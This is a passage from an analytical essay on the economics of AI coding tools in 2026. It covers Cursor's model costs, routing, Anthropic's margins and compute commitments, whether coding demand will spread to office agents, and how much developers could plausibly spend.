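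There is less information about which models Cursor's customers use. Truell responded to OpenAI's announcement by saying that its models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, replied that token use doesn't measure revenue or value, and asked him to show his calculation.

The 5% and the $1 billion could both be right. If Cursor had $2.7 billion in revenue and a gross margin of minus 20% in the spring, its direct costs were about $3.2 billion a year, and OpenAI's $1 billion was nearly a third of that. For 5% of traffic to account for nearly a third of the cost, OpenAI's models would have to cost more than eight times as much per token as the rest. This is conceivable because much of Cursor's traffic could be running on cheap models such as Composer.

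But OpenAI's share of traffic may also have fallen between the spring and August. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May and by July was offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX. If that share did fall, Cursor moved a lot of work away from OpenAI within a few months while its revenue grew. That would be good evidence that a coding tool can do well while paying frontier labs less.

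### Do buyers want the newest model?

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, which is the best evidence that coding tools need frontier models. Customers have also turned down cheaper alternatives. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4 cost about seven times as much per token as GPT-5 for certain tasks, and VentureBeat warned that customers might leave Anthropic quickly. A year later, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about 12 times as high.

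VentureBeat also cites a Menlo Ventures survey of 150 technical leaders, which found that companies move to the newest models within weeks, whatever the cost. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

However, the newest model isn't always the most expensive one. Sacra lists Sonnet 5.5 at half the price of Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.1 at two and a half times the price of Opus. A customer who switched from an old Opus to a new Sonnet would raise the 80% figure while moving to a cheaper class of model. The figure is strong evidence that customers want recent models, but much weaker evidence that they want the most capable ones. Businesses' slow adoption of Fable suggests that many don't want the most capable model, at least at that price.

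Many companies can use more than one model. In July 2026 Cursor launched a router, a program that sends each request to whichever model suits it. According to Simplify, it saved three large customers 30–50% compared with using Opus 4.8. Three customers, presumably picked by the seller, are weak evidence, but savings of that size are plausible. Suppose a company spends $100 on a frontier model, and a router moves the easier 60% of the work to a model that costs a fifth as much. The company now pays $40 for the hard tasks and $12 for the easy ones, so its bill falls by 48%.

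Routing costs the lab more than it saves the customer, unless the lab also owns the cheap model. The lab's revenue otherwise falls by 60%, from $100 to $40. The frontier model still accounts for 77% of the customer's remaining spending while doing 40% of the work. So routing could greatly shrink the market for frontier models without coming close to eliminating it. The market might not shrink at all if companies respond to lower bills by giving agents more work.

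Cheap models are also becoming easier for cautious companies to use. Sacra reports that American hosting firms offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 on US servers without keeping customers' data. That should reassure companies that were unwilling to send their code to China, though some may distrust a Chinese model wherever it runs.

The labs have responded partly by cutting prices. Anthropic says this cost it roughly $600 million between the second and third quarters. That was only about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, but it was slightly more than the company's operating loss of $567 million. If customers had used just as much at the old prices, Anthropic would have roughly broken even.

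A pause at Anthropic could be a better test of what customers want. On 30 November Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He also delayed training the next model by at least six weeks. The announcement is a little surprising because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presented slowing down in its October prospectus as something the whole industry would have to do together. Anthropic also argued there that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research.

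If the pause lasted six months, nearly all the frontier models Anthropic had on general sale would be more than six months old. Its share of revenue from "new" models would then collapse whatever customers wanted, so total spending is the better measure. If customers moved to newer models from OpenAI and Google, that would suggest they want the frontier. If they stayed and kept spending, last autumn's models were probably good enough for them, though some might stay because switching is a nuisance. We would learn very little from a pause of a few weeks.

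### Strong demand and thin profits

Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. The third-quarter margin amounts to an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion on revenue of $17.0 billion. Without the adjustment, the company lost $567 million. The $3.1 billion difference consists of share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, including about $2 billion for matching donations. It seems fair to exclude the donations when judging how profitable the product is. Share-based pay is harder to ignore, because Anthropic would otherwise have to pay its engineers more in cash.

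The second-quarter margin may also have been unusually good. Analytics Drift notes that SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced rate for computing in May and June. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which it blames for most of the decline. Its total spending on computing rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. That total includes training models as well as serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate a gross margin. Futurum Group puts the gross margin at roughly 50% around the middle of 2026, and Anthropic projects 77% by 2028.

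*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half, which provides little information about coding. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to Anthropic's rising value, which forced the company to revalue notes that convert into shares. Operating cash flow was positive, at $6.6 billion over nine months.

OpenAI spent $1.60 for every $1 it took in during 2025, down from $2.37 the year before, according to Fortune (2026). Its operating loss still more than doubled, to $20.9 billion. Fortune points out that research would be the hardest cost to cut, because labs keep their customers only by having the best models.

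Demand for new models therefore both helps and hurts labs. If customers want a model less than six months old, a lab has to keep paying for training just to keep its existing revenue. Training is then closer to a running cost than a one-off investment, and a gross margin that excludes it makes the business look better than it is. If customers were content with old models, a lab could spend less on training, but cheap open-weight models would catch up with what it was selling.

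Anthropic's dependence on its five largest customers fell further during 2026. They supplied about 25% of revenue over the first nine months but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies around 29% in the first half. Ramp finds that the top 1% of business customers supply 80% of revenue at both labs, and PYMNTS quotes Ramp economist Kharazian calling this a concentration risk "unseen in any other software category we track". But 1% of a large customer base is still many companies. About 11,900 of Anthropic's roughly 40 million customers supply 74% of its revenue, so it could easily survive losing one of them. The bigger danger is that they all learn to route easy work to cheaper models at about the same time.

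Some of the money that customers pay Anthropic goes to SpaceX, which owns Cursor. Asplund puts Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month, more than three times what Cursor was bringing in. It isn't clear that SpaceX makes much profit from the contract. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports a third-quarter operating profit of $2.79 billion, including $2.37 billion from Starlink, which leaves about $0.4 billion for rockets and AI together.

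Anthropic has committed to far more computing than it uses today. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, of which $447.5 billion falls before 2031. That averages about $105 billion a year, well above its revenue run rate of about $80 billion at the end of October. Its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments could cover a shortfall for a while. But after the first 12 months the average rises to about $116 billion a year, and Anthropic would need sales of about $200 billion a year to keep computing at the third quarter's 58% of revenue. Even if customers kept buying at October's rate for years, Anthropic could not pay for its computing out of revenue.

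## Is coding an early sign of wider demand for AI agents?

Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, expects office work to be a bigger market than coding. In a 2026 interview reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Predicts Demand For Cowork Agent To Dwarf Claude Code*, he said engineers make up only 2–5% of staff at the average large company. He thinks Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, is more likely to appeal to "the rest of us".

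Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 400 are engineers. If each engineer uses $856 of AI a month, as developers did at the company He and colleagues studied, the company pays about $342,000 a month for its engineers' AI use. The other 9,600 employees would cost $720,000 a month, more than twice as much, at $75 each, which is roughly what Anthropic's large customers pay for the average non-coding user. But if only a quarter of those employees used the product, they would cost $180,000, about half as much as the engineers. Smith's prediction therefore depends on how many office workers use agents and how much work they give them.

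### Why coding might have come first

Agents first became reliable at coding, but their cycle of reading files, acting and checking the result isn't specific to code. An agent closing a company's monthly accounts could read the invoices, match them to bank payments, check the totals and recheck whatever doesn't match. Sacra expects similar uses in finance, where an agent could update an analyst's model and draft the presentation, and in law, where it could check agreements against a firm's standard terms.

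Cowork already works roughly like this. According to the prospectus passages that Rijo quotes, it reads files, moves between applications and carries out multi-step tasks, while "the underlying code is abstracted away". Some office work may therefore become coding that the user never sees.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that Claude Code "may be a preview of where knowledge work is headed", though Anthropic has an interest in investors believing this. Willison, who is independent of the labs, similarly argues in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that agents for coding and general work are the first AI products to find customers willing to pay high prices. ChatGPT, by contrast, had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers. This is a good argument that agents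 earn more than chatbots, but weaker evidence of demand for agents in office work, because Willison treats Claude Code, Cowork and Codex as one category, and coding could account for most of the revenue.

People who expect agents to spread also point out that developers tend to adopt new tools early. Other office workers sometimes follow, as they did with the messaging app Slack, but not always. For decades, programmers have used version control, which records every change to a file and lets them undo it, but many lawyers still email each other documents with version numbers in the file names.

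### What makes coding unusual

The private-markets research firm PitchBook is more worried about Anthropic's dependence on coding. In *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, its analysts warn that if companies' spending on coding levels off or splits among specialised tools, Anthropic's revenue base "narrows before it diversifies". Several features of coding make that worry reasonable.

The most important difference between coding and most other office work is that software can test code automatically. During training, a lab can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass. At work, an agent can also run tests and fix what fails before anyone looks at the code. Some other office work has similar checks. For example, accounts have to balance, and a tax form with a missing field gets rejected. But no test can establish that a marketing plan is good,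 and the lack of a vital clause in a contract can go unnoticed for years.

Training data is also plentiful for code, because programmers have published a vast amount of it and labs can generate more automatically. In July 2025 The Information reported that some investors therefore expected companies like Cursor to replicate the labs' coding models. Researchers told its reporters that complex coding was harder to teach, because labs had to spend a lot of time with developers, learn how they worked and turn that into training data. Labs could do the same with accountants or lawyers, so coding's data advantage may shrink, but they would have to repeat the effort for each profession.

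Coding is already digital, as is much of the work in finance, law and marketing, while nursing and construction are mostly physical. Even in an office, an AI agent may lack a crucial fact because two people settled it over the phone.

A developer can usually undo a bad code change in seconds, whereas a payment or a court filing is much harder to reverse. Companies can require a person to approve such actions first, but that person must be able to recognise a mistake. Anthropic's data on this are fairly encouraging. Anthropic had a model rate how well each Claude Code user understood the task, and looked for firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's confirmation. It found this evidence in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate knowledge. The rating measured knowledge of the subject, so an accountant who had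 never programmed could count as an expert. Lawyers should therefore be able to spot many of an agent's legal mistakes, though reading a contract takes longer than running a test.

Finally, labs employ thousands of engineers who use their coding agents every day and can fix what annoys them. But labs also employ salespeople and lawyers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that as agents spread through the company, it closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools. This is evidence that agents are useful outside coding, but few workplaces could be more favourable to them. The paper also reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, whereas in coding, automatic tests do some of that checking.

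### Who uses agents for other work?

More than half of Anthropic's customers that spend over $100,000 a year reportedly use both its developer platform and its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. That share could have risen without demand spreading beyond coding. A bank that used the platform to build a code-review tool and bought Claude Code for its programmers would count as using both, even if nobody outside its engineering department used either.

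Anthropic's study of Claude Code is more informative because it classifies what people were doing. It covers about 400,000 sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent on data analysis and written documents rose from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups outside software.

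Many of these new users were still making software, though. Anthropic classifies a lawyer who writes a script to find missing clauses as a legal user. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. This suggests that agents let people in other professions write useful programs, which should increase spending on AI coding, but it doesn't show that agents can do the rest of a lawyer's job.

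The study also leaves out automated use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, and the model could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions. The study counts every session equally, whether it cost ten cents or $100, so non-coding work could make up a fifth of sessions but a much smaller share of revenue.

Anthropic (2026), in the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, found that computing tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its main app. According to PPC Land, their share had fallen by 18% since August 2025 but had risen by 14% in Anthropic's API traffic. So some of the apparent shift away from coding is people moving their coding from the chat window to Claude Code. Personal use of the app also rose, from 35% to 42% of conversations, but that is weak evidence of what employers will buy.

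In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that 15% of chat and Cowork conversations produced documents and reports, and about a sixth produced code and other technical work. People used the expensive Opus models in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Wider use of agents may therefore add less demand for frontier models than the number of new users suggests. But some users may have chosen a cheaper model only because their plan limits how much they can use Opus.

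The index's API sample covers only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so it misses sales through cloud companies, which bring in nearly half of revenue. Most of the index's results also combine Cowork with ordinary chat. The two will become harder to separate because Anthropic began merging them in September.

Scientists' use of Claude Code shows that the line between coding and other work can be blurry. An Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions found that data analysis accounted for 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). A biologist analysing an experiment in Claude Code is probably running code, but the money may come from a research budget. For an AI lab's revenue, that is new demand whether or not the work is classed as coding.

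Anthropic also says in its prospectus that people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same point after launch. But Anthropic's revenue run rate had grown from about $1 billion at the start of 2025, shortly before it launched Claude Code, to about $9 billion at the end of that year, shortly before it launched Cowork. Anthropic had many more existing customers by then, so Cowork could easily have started faster even if each customer was less interested in it.

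OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many labs' models, publishes token counts for each model. According to Sacra, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third in one week of August 2026, shortly after OpenAI cut its price, and Anthropic's Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter warns that tokens don't translate directly into users or spending. Its data also exclude customers who buy directly from a lab, probably including most large companies. The ranking is therefore better evidence about price-conscious developers than about office workers.

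The best sign of paid demand outside coding may come from legal software. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. Spellbook was evidently spending enough on models for the choice of supplier to matter. As with Cursor, a lab had begun competing with its own customer.

### Do coding agents cause people to spend more?

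Anthropic's 20-fold spending gap applies only to the top 5% of Claude Code users. Investors might take it as a forecast of what other employees will spend once they have agents too, especially if they read the opening summary of the 华尔街见闻 article, which presents the gap as typical of everyone who uses Claude Code.

The heaviest users in any group spend more than average, even if everyone in the group does the same job. If 95 people each spend $50 a month and five each spend $1,000, the top 5% spend about ten times the group's average.

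The people who choose Claude Code also differ from those who don't. Many are engineers with a long list of tasks that suit an agent. Giving Claude Code to a personnel manager who spends $75 a month probably wouldn't raise her bill to $1,500, because she has far fewer such tasks. A better test would follow the same employees before and after they got access, and compare them with similar colleagues who never got it.

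### How much could developers spend?

Anthropic's run rate was about $80 billion at the end of October 2026. If it tripled every year from there, growth would be slowing, because the third quarter's pace of 47% a quarter compounds to almost fivefold in a year.

Counts of the world's professional developers depend on who is included, so the table uses a round figure of 30 million. It shows how much each developer would have to spend if all of Anthropic's revenue came from coding and Anthropic had no competitors. With 20 million developers, the amounts would be 50% higher.

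| End of October | Anthropic's run rate | Yearly spending per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $80 billion | $2,700 |
| 2027 | $240 billion | $8,000 |
| 2028 | $720 billion | $24,000 |
| 2029 | $2.2 trillion | $72,000 |

A $20 monthly subscription for every developer would bring in only $7 billion a year. At the $856 a month that He and colleagues recorded, developers would spend $308 billion a year, or about $10,300 each. That would cover the 2027 figure, but only if developers everywhere spent as much as those at an enthusiastic company with no cap on AI spending, and Anthropic received over three-quarters of the money. If it received half, or $154 billion, coding could sustain the tripling only until about the middle of 2027.

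Actual spending is much lower. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies receive 70% of the $34 billion. The total is about $1,100 for each of 30 million developers. It could grow roughly ninefold before average spending per developer matched that in He and colleagues' study. That would be a huge business, but still less than half of what Anthropic alone would need in 2028.

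OpenAI's own usage gives a high estimate of potential demand. In November 2026, the company reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At that rate, 30 million developers would spend $18 trillion a year, more than half of US GDP. But OpenAI calculated the figure at list prices, which it doesn't pay for its own models, and its researchers do unusually valuable work. The figure shows that one person can use an enormous amount of AI when it's free to them, but ordinary employers would stop buying long before they reached that level.

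If developers provided $308 billion of the $720 billion needed in 2028, office workers would have to supply the other $412 billion. At current spending of $75 a month each, that would take about 460 million office workers, and there may not be that many. More plausibly, a smaller number would have to give their agents far more work.

The usual objection to a ceiling like this is that people want more software when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons's observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. A small shop that could never afford a programmer might order its own booking system, and an accountant might have an agent write a program to use just once. The number of professional developers would then no longer limit spending on coding.

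For a lab's revenue to grow, though, use has to rise faster than prices fall. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers would have to run about 67% more tasks to spend the same amount.

The evidence is mixed. 许 concludes in *AI交易裂缝扩大* that the data so far don't support the paradox. Goldman Sachs found that total demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since December 2025, but demand for high-margin frontier models had grown only half as fast. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, suspects that demand looks unlimited only when computing is almost free.

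Anthropic's revenue suggests this is too pessimistic. An index of what its customers actually pay per token fell by about half between mid-September and late October, according to 许, yet the company's revenue run rate rose by about 14% in October. If both figures are right, customers must have roughly doubled their token use. Some of the fall in the index may reflect customers switching to cheaper models or reusing more text at a discount, so part of the extra use may not have been for frontier models.
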